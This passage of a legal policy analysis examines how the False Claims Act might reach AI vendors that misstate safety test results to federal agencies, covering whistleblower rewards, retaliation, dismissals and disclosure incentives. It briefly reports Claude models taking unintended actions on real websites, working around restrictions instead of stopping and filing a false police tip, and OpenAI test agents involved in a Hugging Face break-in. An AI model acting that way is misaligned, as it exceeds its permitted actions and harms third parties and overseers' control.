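If the Alder 4 case settled for $16 million, the researcher would receive between $2.4 million and $4 million with the department's help, or up to $4.8 million without it. His lawyers would normally take part of that. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for taking part in it gets nothing.

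Those sums are less tempting to employees of a large AI developer than they would be to machine shop workers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Tech Policy Press. That is more than twice the Johnson Controls reward, and a relator may wait years and receive nothing. The reward also depends on the contract price, so someone who exposed a lie about a model that each agency bought for $1 would earn very little.

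### Protection from retaliation

The Act gives employees, contractors and agents a separate right to sue if their employer punishes them for trying to stop false claims. The researcher could get his job back, twice his lost pay with interest, and his legal costs. He has three years to sue and does not have to file a qui tam suit first. Courts generally ask whether he reasonably believed that the company was defrauding the government, whether the company knew he was raising that concern, and whether it punished him for it.

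How he words his warning therefore matters. If he writes "this model is too dangerous to release" and the company fires him, the FCA probably does not protect him, because he has not mentioned a false claim. He has a much stronger case if he writes "we told the agency 46, and the right number is 180". Safety researchers are more likely to think about danger than about invoices, and many may not know what their company told the government.

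The company will usually give another reason for the dismissal, and the researcher will have to show that this reason is a pretext. The Act may also not protect him if the company retaliates after he has left, for example by warning other developers not to hire him. The Tenth Circuit held in 2018 that the Act does not protect former employees from such treatment, but the Sixth Circuit held in 2021 that it does.

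### Bars on a relator's suit

A court must normally dismiss a private suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, in a federal report, hearing, audit or investigation, or in a federal case to which the government is a party. The suit can continue if the Justice Department objects to dismissal or the relator is an "original source". A relator can qualify by having independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public and giving it to the government before filing.

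AI developers' mishaps are widely publicized, so this bar could matter more for them than for most contractors. Many courts ask whether both the false statement and the true facts were public. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in made public how OpenAI's test agents had communicated. If a newspaper had also quoted a developer's claim that its agents could not communicate that way, an outsider who sued based on the two would probably lose. But if the developer had made the claim only in a certificate to one agency, the false statement would still be secret. Courts disagree about whether a company's own website counts as news media, so it is unclear whether claims in system cards count as public.

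A request under the Freedom of Information Act can trigger the same bar. Daniel Kirk's suit against Schindler Elevator relied partly on records his wife had requested from the Labor Department, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the department's written responses were public reports. A campaign group that used such a request to obtain a vendor's safety certificate could face the same objection. The Alder 4 researcher avoids most of this trouble if he goes to the government before a reporter.

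The first-to-file rule can block a researcher's suit even if nothing about the alleged fraud is public. While one relator's suit is pending, only the government can bring a related suit based on the same facts. Because the first suit is under seal, a second researcher on the Alder 4 team could spend months preparing a complaint without knowing that a colleague had already filed one. Researchers who trust one another can sue together, as two members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team did.

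Confidentiality agreements are less of a legal obstacle than employees may fear. Courts often refuse to enforce them against a relator who takes documents reasonably related to the alleged fraud, and federal trade-secret law protects someone who confidentially discloses a secret to a lawyer or government official only to report a suspected violation of law. The Ninth Circuit has also refused to enforce a release that an employee signed before suing, when the government did not yet know of the allegations. However, the same court upheld General Dynamics' claim for breach of confidentiality against Mary Cafasso, a relator who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of the company's data. Under that ruling, the researcher could defend copying the score sheet, but not Alder 4's weights. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that even an unenforceable agreement can keep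 people quiet, because they still have to worry about being sued.

Cases involving classified work are harder to pursue. If the researcher tested a version of Alder 4 for a secret military programme, giving the details to a lawyer without clearance could be a crime, yet a court will expect the complaint to include details. The government can also invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, which can end a case. The researcher could take the matter to an inspector general whose staff have clearance, but the agency would control what happened next.

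### Other protections for AI whistleblowers

The table compares the FCA with two other laws and a bill that could protect the researcher. Congress and California wrote the other three to protect people who report problems, and none gives the whistleblower a share of the money recovered.

| Law | What a worker can report | To whom | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | False claims for federal money | Managers, lawyers, the government or a court | 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery |
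| Federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Violations of law related to a federal contract, gross waste or mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, the Justice Department, courts, or managers who investigate misconduct | None |
| California's SB 53 | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues | None |
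| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers from AI, or weaknesses that could let someone steal a model | Government officials or the company | None |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but it had not become law when Tech Policy Press wrote about it in August. The proposal would protect a worker who reports a serious danger even if no law forbids what the company is doing, and no contract or confidentiality agreement could waive that protection. SB 53 protects warnings about danger only if the risk is catastrophic. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *KKC Tech Analyst Highlights Urgent Gaps in AI Regulation and Whistleblower Law* (2025) adds that SB 53's definition of a covered employee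 is narrow.

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, but which releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the results in public. Bullock and Arnold doubt that current law would protect an employee who told the government. If the company also sent the false results to an agency that bought the model, the FCA could protect the employee. The employee could also sue in the government's name and receive a share of the recovery. If the company had instead reported the results honestly and sold the model anyway, the FCA would offer the employee nothing, and the proposed act would be much more useful.

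The contractor law already protects some warnings about danger, and it may be the better choice for someone who works on a federal contract and only wants to keep their job. It gives less protection to workers in the intelligence agencies' supply chain. A similar law covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Nobody has publicly alleged that the dispute involves a false claim for federal money, but safety researchers are the kind of employees who would have to come forward in an FCA case.

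The dismissals were public by October 2, when Tech Times UK published *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). On October 9, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", called this a breach of trust, and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

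The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

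Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. On October 29, twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter asking what the researchers had shared and why that justified firing them. They also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

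An outsider cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company has good reasons to control who sees details of its security, and staff who turn on disappearing messages make it harder to check what they shared. But the dismissals could discourage other employees whatever the reason for them, as the three researchers fear. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

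Even the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not have helped the three. According to Bullock and Arnold, it covers reports to government officials and within the company, but not to watchdog groups. METR is a private non-profit, although a company that hires an outside evaluator might find it awkward to call talking to that evaluator an outside disclosure. The employees who reportedly warned executives would have a better claim under the bill because they spoke up inside the company. For the FCA to protect them, their warnings would need some connection to a false claim for payment.

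### Suits built from public data

Relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, breaking the record of 980 set the year before, according to the Justice Department. They had filed more than 780 in fiscal 2026 by April, a little over halfway through the year, Gibson Dunn reports. Much of the growth comes from people lawyers call data miners, who have never worked for the companies they sue and who search public records for signs of fraud, increasingly with AI. They have filed nearly half of all qui tam suits since 2024, according to *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026). If data miners filed 45 per cent of the suits in fiscal 2025, other relators filed about 700.

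Data miners do best where there are many claims to compare, as in health care or the pandemic loan programme. A miner doesn't need to speak to anyone at a business to find that it borrowed more than the rules allowed. An AI vendor may send an agency only twelve invoices a year, and they would look normal even if the safety tests behind the sale never happened.

An outsider could still rerun a published test on a public model and compare the results with the system card. If Alder 4's card reported prohibited help in 2.3 per cent of attempts and the outsider measured 9 per cent, the difference would be a reason to look further. However, an insider might know whether the agency's version had different filters and what the vendor had told the agency, while the outsider would not.

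The growth in filings may make the researcher's case harder to notice. Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor now at a defence firm, told Bantz that the suits are overwhelming government lawyers. In April 2026 the Justice Department began a programme, FOCUS, that invites data miners to show that their methods are reliable. The department also has to sort out mistakes in its own analysis. Scott Marrah, a defence lawyer, described a client that received a subpoena after the government misread data that made the company look unusual.

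### The department's power to dismiss

The Justice Department can dismiss a relator's suit over the relator's objection, as long as the relator has a chance to be heard. The leading case is *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). Jesse Polansky, a doctor, had accused a consulting company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The government declined to join, and he pursued the case for years before the department decided that the burden of producing documents outweighed the likely recovery. The Supreme Court held that the department can dismiss a suit it initially declined to join if it later intervenes, and that judges should grant such requests in all but exceptional cases.

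The department has since used this power more often. Grassley (2026), who led the 1986 amendments to the Act, cites remarks by Brenna Jenny that it dismissed 25 suits over relators' objections in 2025, compared with about six a year under the previous administration. Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that Paul Perkins, a former department official, said in September 2026 that he expects the department to use the power "more aggressively". He said revised guidelines encourage prosecutors to dismiss more suits, including ones the department had earlier declined to join, and let defendants ask for dismissal. Perkins oversaw the revisions and now leads the FCA practice at a law firm that defends companies, so he knows the policy well, but his clients would benefit from it.

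Twenty-five dismissals equal only about 2 per cent of the number of suits relators filed that year, and some of those suits may have been weak ones from data miners. Relators in AI cases have a more specific reason to worry, because the agency that bought the model may not support them. According to Grassley, Jenny listed lack of support from the allegedly defrauded agency as one ground for dismissal. Grassley replies that an agency may withhold support because it is embarrassed that it missed the fraud or wants to protect its own decisions from scrutiny. The officials who chose a language model may have promoted it inside the government, their agency may depend on it, and a suit over a false score could reveal that they relied on the score without checking it.

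### Whether private suits are constitutional

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused medical companies in Florida of exaggerating how ill their patients were to collect more from Medicare. In 2024 a federal judge, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed the case, finding the qui tam provisions unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers of the United States. Mizelle reasoned that a relator holds a continuing position and exercises significant federal authority, and is therefore an officer whom nobody has properly appointed.

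The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. It held that a relator's position is not continuing, because it lasts for only one case and the reward is not a regular salary. The position is also personal, because if a relator dies, a representative continues the case on the relator's behalf and nobody fills a vacant office, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. That decided the appeal, so the court did not consider how much authority relators have.

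The appeals court sent the defendants' two other arguments back to Mizelle. One rests on the clause that gives executive power to the president, and the other on the president's duty to "take Care" that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants essentially argue that a private person should not decide when to enforce federal law. The department's power to dismiss suits is a good answer to that argument, because it leaves the final decision with the executive branch. If the department keeps using that power, relators' suits may be more likely to be dismissed but easier to defend under the Constitution.

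Another challenge to qui tam suits is pending in the Third Circuit, where Janssen is appealing a $1.64 billion verdict. The court heard arguments in March 2026 and later appointed a mediator, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), so the case could settle before the court rules on the challenge. In a similar case in the Fifth Circuit, the Justice Department has stepped in to defend qui tam suits. Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have expressed doubts about these suits, but the Supreme Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026.

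For now, relators can sue nationwide. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is among the appeals courts that upheld their suits before the Eleventh Circuit did (Seyfarth, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026). If the Supreme Court ended private suits, the Justice Department could still sue, but it would have to find the evidence without relators, who started most of the cybersecurity cases.

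### Political priorities and "neutrality"

The department's choice of cases depends partly on who is president. In May 2025 it began the Civil Rights Fraud Initiative, which applies the FCA to federal contractors and grant recipients whose diversity programmes the department considers discriminatory. The initiative's first settlement came eleven months later, when IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043.

Most federal contracts require a company to certify that it will not discriminate by race, colour, national origin or sex. The government alleged that IBM had broken that promise in ways that included linking bonuses to demographic targets and using "diverse interview slates", according to the Justice Department's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination*. IBM denied liability, and no court ruled on the theory. The case appears to have come from the government's own investigation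 rather than a whistleblower, according to Latham & Watkins' *IBM Pays $17 Million in First DEI-Related False Claims Act Resolution* (2026). In September 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to pay $25 million over similar allegations, also without admitting wrongdoing.

The two settlements total about $42 million, not far below the $52 million from all nine cybersecurity settlements of fiscal 2025. The department reached them under existing law by applying a familiar certification to practices that many companies had openly adopted and that earlier administrations had not treated as fraud.

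The Justice Department could do something similar with M-26-04's neutrality terms. It could enforce these before any terms about severe risks, because the neutrality terms are already going into contracts and the president has made the subject a priority. According to Husch Blackwell, the five priorities of the department's new fraud division include fraud in government purchasing but not AI safety.

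A neutrality case could still be hard to win. People disagree about whether an answer on abortion or immigration is neutral, and a plaintiff would have to prove that the vendor knew its description was false. Falsity would be much easier to prove if the vendor had invented a neutrality score, or had said its model had no instructions on political topics when hidden instructions told it to avoid one. The department can investigate without a strong case. A vendor that faces demands for its training guides, internal messages and system instructions may prefer to settle or change its product, even if it thinks it would win in court.

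Safety cases would more likely begin with a relator like the Alder 4 researcher than with the department, which has given no sign of looking for them. Such a case could outlast the administration in office when it began. A plaintiff normally has at least six years to sue, so a vendor that signed a false safety certificate in December 2026 could still face a suit in late 2032, nearly four years into the next presidential term.

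## Whether fear of liability would reduce disclosure

A vendor can lower its risk under the FCA without making its model safer, by giving the government less to sue over. It might say less about its tests, make vaguer commitments, run fewer tests so that it has less to report, or stop selling to federal agencies. If many developers did this, agencies could put more trust in the statements they received but would know less overall. The public would also know less, because developers write most of their system cards and incident reports for the public as well as for agencies.

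### Saying less

A system card can run to hundreds of pages, and the developer chose to include most of what is in it. A lawyer who reviews the card before it goes into a bid has a good reason to cut a sentence about biological weapons, because a deleted sentence cannot turn out to be false and few agencies will notice that it is missing.

The law sets a minimum level of disclosure, because a vendor cannot safely stay silent when its contract requires an answer. M-26-04 directs agencies to request a card, the GSA AI clause requires notices, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. But this minimum is low, because neither federal text specifies what a card must contain about severe risks. A vendor could probably replace a two-hundred-page card with a five-page one and still comply.

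The half-truth rule can either increase or reduce disclosure. A vendor that mentions an outside test must not leave out anything about it that would change a reader's impression. Some vendors will add the missing information, and others will delete the whole passage. Adding it gives a vendor some protection, because an agency that knew about a weakness before it paid cannot easily claim that the vendor deceived it.

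If fear of liability reduced disclosure, the public could lose reports like *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026. It disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

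The GSA AI clause would probably not have required any of this, because the agencies owned the websites and were not customers whose data the model was handling. If Anthropic had needed to certify the report to a federal buyer, a cautious lawyer might have reduced it to the dates of the search, the method and the number of incidents found. The lawyer might have cut the company's view that the impact was minimal, since that is an opinion, along with any explanation of why the models behaved as they did. The lawyer might also have left out the false tip, since it caused little harm and involved no federal customer.

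A certified report might also have come later. Anthropic's account of its hacking incidents in July missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August. If the company had been required to certify the total, it might have finished searching before telling the public about the first three. But the requirement would also have given it a stronger reason to search all the transcripts the first time.

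### Vaguer commitments

A vendor that has to make a disclosure can choose words that are hard to prove false. A recent securities case shows why lawyers might recommend this.

In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its Orion product, which several federal agencies used. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described practices including its password rules and its controls on who could access its systems. The SEC alleged that the company did not follow these practices and that Brown knew it.

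On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. The dismissed claims included those about the company's description of the attack and about its internal accounting controls, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). He let the claim about the Security Statement proceed but found the company's other public statements from before the attack to be "nonactionable puffery", according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. The company therefore spent another sixteen months in court over its more specific assurances, after the claims about its general ones had been dismissed.

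The case ended without a finding on whether the Security Statement was false. The parties told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but in November the SEC permanently dropped its remaining claims. SolarWinds and Brown agreed only to waive any claims against the government arising from the litigation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion.

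An FCA plaintiff might have had an easier time with the same document. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that the company published the Security Statement for customers, nearly a year before it had public investors. That was a serious problem for the SEC's claim that the statement deceived investors. But the FCA protects the government as a customer, so a relator would instead have had to show that an agency received the statement and that it could have affected a payment.

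Vagueness also disadvantages the vendor. An agency that compares bids carefully will give little credit for "We test rigorously", and the statement gives the vendor no defence later because it doesn't disclose any particular weakness. Agencies can also refuse to accept such statements. A solicitation could require the name of each test, the version of the model and the number of failures, so that a bid offering only general assurances would be incomplete.

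Developers have already softened some of their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its riskier models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and in 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. But Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision added a threshold for models that could be used to manipulate people on a large scale.

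The companies publicly attributed these changes to competition, lessons from using the frameworks, and the need for flexibility. None cited liability as a reason, but this is weak evidence about their motives because a company worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to say so. The dates of the two spring 2025 revisions are better evidence. Both came before the White House memorandum and more than a year before the GSA AI clause, so fear of suits over federal AI certifications probably did not cause them. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework, which should make later changes easier to study.

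### What each choice might cost

Suppose the vendor of Alder 4 is bidding for the $40 million contract and expects a $10 million profit if it wins. It can report specific test results, offer a vague assurance or say nothing about misuse. Reporting specific results requires the $100,000 test. If the vendor later has to settle an FCA case, it will pay $16 million plus $4 million in legal costs.

The chances in this example are invented. A vendor that wins with a specific statement has a 0.5 per cent chance of a settlement, a vendor that wins with a vague one has a 0.1 per cent chance, and a vendor that says nothing has no chance of one. If the agency gives credit for detail, the three vendors' chances of winning are 50, 40 and 30 per cent respectively. If it gives no credit, each has a 40 per cent chance.

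| Statement | Cost of the test | Expected cost of settlement, if the vendor wins | Expected gain if detail earns credit | Expected gain if it earns none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | $100,000 | $100,000 | $4.85 million | $3.86 million |
| Vague | $0 | $20,000 | $3.99 million | $3.99 million |
| None | $0 | $0 | $3 million | $4 million |

The agency's scoring matters much more here than the FCA does. If detail earns credit, the specific statement is worth about $860,000 more than the vague one. If detail earns no credit, silence is the best choice, but it beats the specific statement by only $140,000, of which $100,000 is the cost of the test. If the solicitation requires the results, a vendor that says nothing cannot win, so its expected gain is zero.

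The agency does not have to give much credit for a specific statement. If a vendor has a 40 per cent chance of winning with a vague statement, a specific one is worth as much to the vendor if it raises that chance to about 41.3 per cent.

Fear of liability would change the decision if the vendor thought a suit was much more likely. When the agency gives credit for detail, the vendor would switch to the vague statement if it put the chance of a settlement above about 9 per cent. That threshold would fall to about 2 per cent if the vendor expected the government to demand a refund of the full price, which would raise the settlement to $80 million. A vendor that keeps its score sheets and corrects its errors should face a chance of settlement well below either figure. But an honest vendor may still have to pay for an investigation that finds nothing. A 5 per cent chance of spending $2 million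 on one would add $100,000 to the expected cost of winning.

Small companies can less easily afford these costs. A reseller that expects to earn $200,000 from a contract would spend half of that on the test, and one settlement could ruin the company. The people who make the decision may also give the risks different weights from those in the table. A company's lawyers are likely to get the blame if it is sued, but nobody may ever learn that a vague paragraph in the bid lost it a contract.

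### Testing less

Having test results can put a company in a worse legal position. MORSECORP's position became much worse after a consultant told it the true score. Likewise, a vendor that never checks its guardrails may never have to give the seven-day notice under the GSA AI clause.

Industry groups noticed the same problem from the contractor's side. The March 2026 draft of the clause already required notice within seven days of a change that materially increased bias. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that a contractor might not detect such a change unless it ran benchmarks continuously. That objection is fair for a company that resells someone else's model, but for a developer that updates its own model, it is closer to a reason to run the benchmarks.

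The FCA's definition of knowledge, which includes deliberate ignorance, is the main protection against vendors avoiding tests so that they don't learn of problems. A vendor is deliberately ignorant if it suspects its model's refusal rate has fallen and cancels the next test to avoid finding out. Records of the cancellation would be good evidence of this, particularly if they included the reason.

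The protection applies only where the vendor has made a statement or accepted a duty that the missing test would check. If the contract doesn't cover biological weapons and the vendor makes no statement about them, the vendor can skip that test without making a false claim. The FCA therefore discourages a vendor from remaining ignorant of whether its own statements are true, but it does not require anyone to investigate dangers outside those statements and duties.

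Large developers have other reasons to keep testing. SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both require them to assess severe risks, and they need to know what a model can do before they sell it. Developers are probably more tempted to skip tests that only a federal customer would want, such as rerunning an evaluation with the exact filters an agency uses. If a developer skipped those, the agency would get results for a configuration other than the one it uses, as allegedly happened with Georgia Tech's score.

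The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that the GSA clause could reduce testing. Contractors often evaluate foreign models in isolated environments, partly to compare their safety with that of American models. The group argued that the June draft's restrictions on foreign components might force companies either to stop this research or to stop selling through GSA's schedules. Any such reduction in testing would have resulted from a purchasing restriction, not the FCA.

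### Leaving the federal market

A company with little federal revenue may see refusing to sell to the government as the simplest protection, because nobody can bring an FCA case over a sale that never happened. Several groups told GSA in 2026 that companies would refuse to sell.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) warned in April that the first draft could discourage AI providers from entering the federal market. It objected to making prime contractors responsible for AI systems they neither owned nor operated, but it did not mention the FCA. In August the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, argued that agencies could end a contract over a failed neutrality test without first disclosing how they would test. It expected companies to raise their prices or turn down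 the work. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) asked for a phased introduction and lighter duties because the burden could fall hardest on small businesses.

The Business Software Alliance addressed the FCA more explicitly, complaining that the draft's neutrality terms "inappropriately" placed liability on contractors "in the False Claims context". It also objected to a duty to report within 72 hours any known failure to follow the clause, which it considered much broader than an ordinary duty to report a security breach.

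Law firms may have added to the alarm. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*, on the March draft, warned that the White House's "material" label could trigger triple damages and penalties "for every non-compliant invoice". But an honest mistake is not a knowing false claim, and the label does not settle materiality.

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule, and some companies warned that they might sell to agencies outside GSA's programmes (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Doing so would free them from GSA's clause but not from the FCA, which applies to federal money however an agency spends it. The White House memorandum would still apply to most purchases of language models.

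These warnings are limited evidence of what companies will do, because they are predictions from groups that wanted easier terms. GSA then gave the groups part of what they wanted, for instance by limiting the 72-hour notice to material violations, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation told Will in October that several parts of the final clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

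The largest developers also seem to want federal customers badly, since OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to agencies for $1 in 2025. The companies most likely to leave the federal market are smaller ones that depend on another developer's model and have to vouch for things they cannot check. If they left, agencies would have fewer vendors to choose from but might lose little safety information, because these companies usually pass on what the developer tells them.

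### How liability has affected disclosure elsewhere

No published study appears to measure how the FCA affects what AI developers disclose. The GSA AI clause has been mandatory only since October 2026, so it would be too early for a good study. Researchers have studied similar questions in finance and medicine, and the aviation industry has long experience with protected reports.

The closest financial example is the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which gave American companies some protection from suits over forecasts that proved wrong. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) compared the forecasts of 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the law. Afterwards, more companies issued sales and earnings forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger for companies at greater risk of being sued, as one would expect if fear of suits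 had held them back. But the study had no comparison group of companies the law did not cover, and technology companies had other reasons to talk about their prospects in the late 1990s.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) used a stronger design. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Because the states acted in different years, the researchers could compare affected companies with unaffected ones at the same time. Companies issued more earnings forecasts and voluntary reports after their state changed its law.

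Being sued also seems to make companies disclose less. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies that faced 827 class actions over their disclosures, filed between 1996 and 2005, and found that they provided less information afterwards, even though the 1995 law protected their forecasts. An AI vendor that had settled one FCA case might react the same way.

Some research suggests that fear of liability can increase disclosure. Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) examined three legal changes that raised or lowered the risk of shareholder suits. Companies issued more forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell, and the change was mainly in forecasts of bad news. This is probably because investors sue over bad news that a company held back, so warning them early helps protect the company. The FCA can create a similar incentive, because a vendor that learns that its statement to an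 agency is wrong is safer if it speaks up. That incentive may be absent for a vendor that has made no statement and so has nothing to correct.

Fear of lawsuits may do less to stop doctors from disclosing errors than they think. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada, where malpractice suits are less of a threat. They found that 98 per cent thought doctors should tell patients about serious errors, but only 58 per cent had ever done so. Attitudes and experience were similar in the two countries. Gallagher and colleagues suggested that the culture of medicine might be a bigger obstacle than the law. AI developers face comparable obstacles, such as embarrassment, trade secrets and launch deadlines, which would remain even if nobody could sue.

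Openness can also reduce liability. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan at the time, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. Still, the health system did not see the increase in lawsuits that lawyers might have predicted.

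The aviation example is less like an experiment because it has no comparison group. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and others to report safety problems, but it was also the agency that punished them for breaking the rules. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. By the late 2010s the system was receiving about 100,000 reports a year. No one knows how many people would have reported without it, but the volume suggests that many professionals will describe their own mistakes if the report goes to someone other than the regulator.

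The financial studies deal mostly with forecasts, the statements a company can most easily stop making. They are therefore a better guide to how fear of liability might affect risk ratings and plans in system cards than to how it might affect required test results. On balance, they suggest that developers could become more guarded about voluntary predictions, particularly after a lawsuit.

### Suits that already discourage openness

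AI developers have reasons to be careful about what they publish even if nobody ever brings an FCA case against them. Before California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the company had called the incident a "warning shot", and METR had published a detailed account of what the agents did. Any developer's lawyer could reasonably ask whether the next such investigation should be public.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Executives may stop giving such warnings if a court accepts them as evidence against the people who gave them.

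Disputes with a federal customer can also reduce disclosure. The D.C. Circuit has backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, though a judge overturned the designation in a separate case. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disagreements with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

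The FCA would add to this pressure, but only for statements with some connection to federal money. It would also give developers a reason to disclose that the other suits mostly do not, because telling a federal customer about a weakness before it pays can defeat the claim that the developer deceived it. California, by contrast, can still argue that a product is dangerous after the developer has told the state about a weakness.

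### Making it safer to report

As in the aviation system, a body with no role in buying AI or prosecuting vendors could collect reports of AI incidents, remove the companies' names and publish the lessons. Congress took a similar approach to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in a 2022 law. Companies will have to report these attacks once the government's rules take effect, and the reports themselves cannot be used as evidence in court.

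This would suit near misses such as the actions in Anthropic's October report. It should protect the report but not the underlying facts. If the Alder 4 vendor filed a protected report about its scoring error, a relator should still be able to use the original score sheets. Otherwise a company could protect any evidence of fraud by putting it in an incident report.

Industry groups would prefer time to correct mistakes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) suggested 30 or 60 days to fix a neutrality problem before a contractor must pay to replace its system, and the Association for Competitive Technology also wanted a fixed period. A correction period would limit what the agency could do under the contract, but it would not stop a relator from suing over invoices that were knowingly false when the vendor sent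 them.

A period for correcting certifications could still help, with little downside for the government. A vendor that discovers an honest mistake lacked scienter when it submitted its earlier invoices, but it needs a clear way to avoid submitting a false one next month. The contract could let it mark an invoice as provisional while it rechecks the figure. The period should begin when a responsible employee first learns of the error. Otherwise, a vendor could hold a researcher's memo for a year and then claim that it had just discovered the problem.

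The coalition also asked for a safe harbour for contractors whose model supplier will not change its terms or share information. The Business Software Alliance wanted broader protection that would let a contractor rely on documents such as published security reports unless it had "actual knowledge" that they were wrong. That would go too far. The FCA also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but a contractor that suspected a document was wrong might have no breach to conceal if the contract treated relying on it as compliance. A reseller that honestly believes what its supplier says already has a good defence.

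Another option is to separate facts from forecasts. An agency could require a signed statement of which tests the vendor ran, on which version and with what results, and ask for the vendor's opinion of future risk in an unsigned section. The 1995 securities law similarly protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not statements about what has already happened. The vendor should still have to be honest in the unsigned section, so it could not write "low" if it privately considered the risk high.

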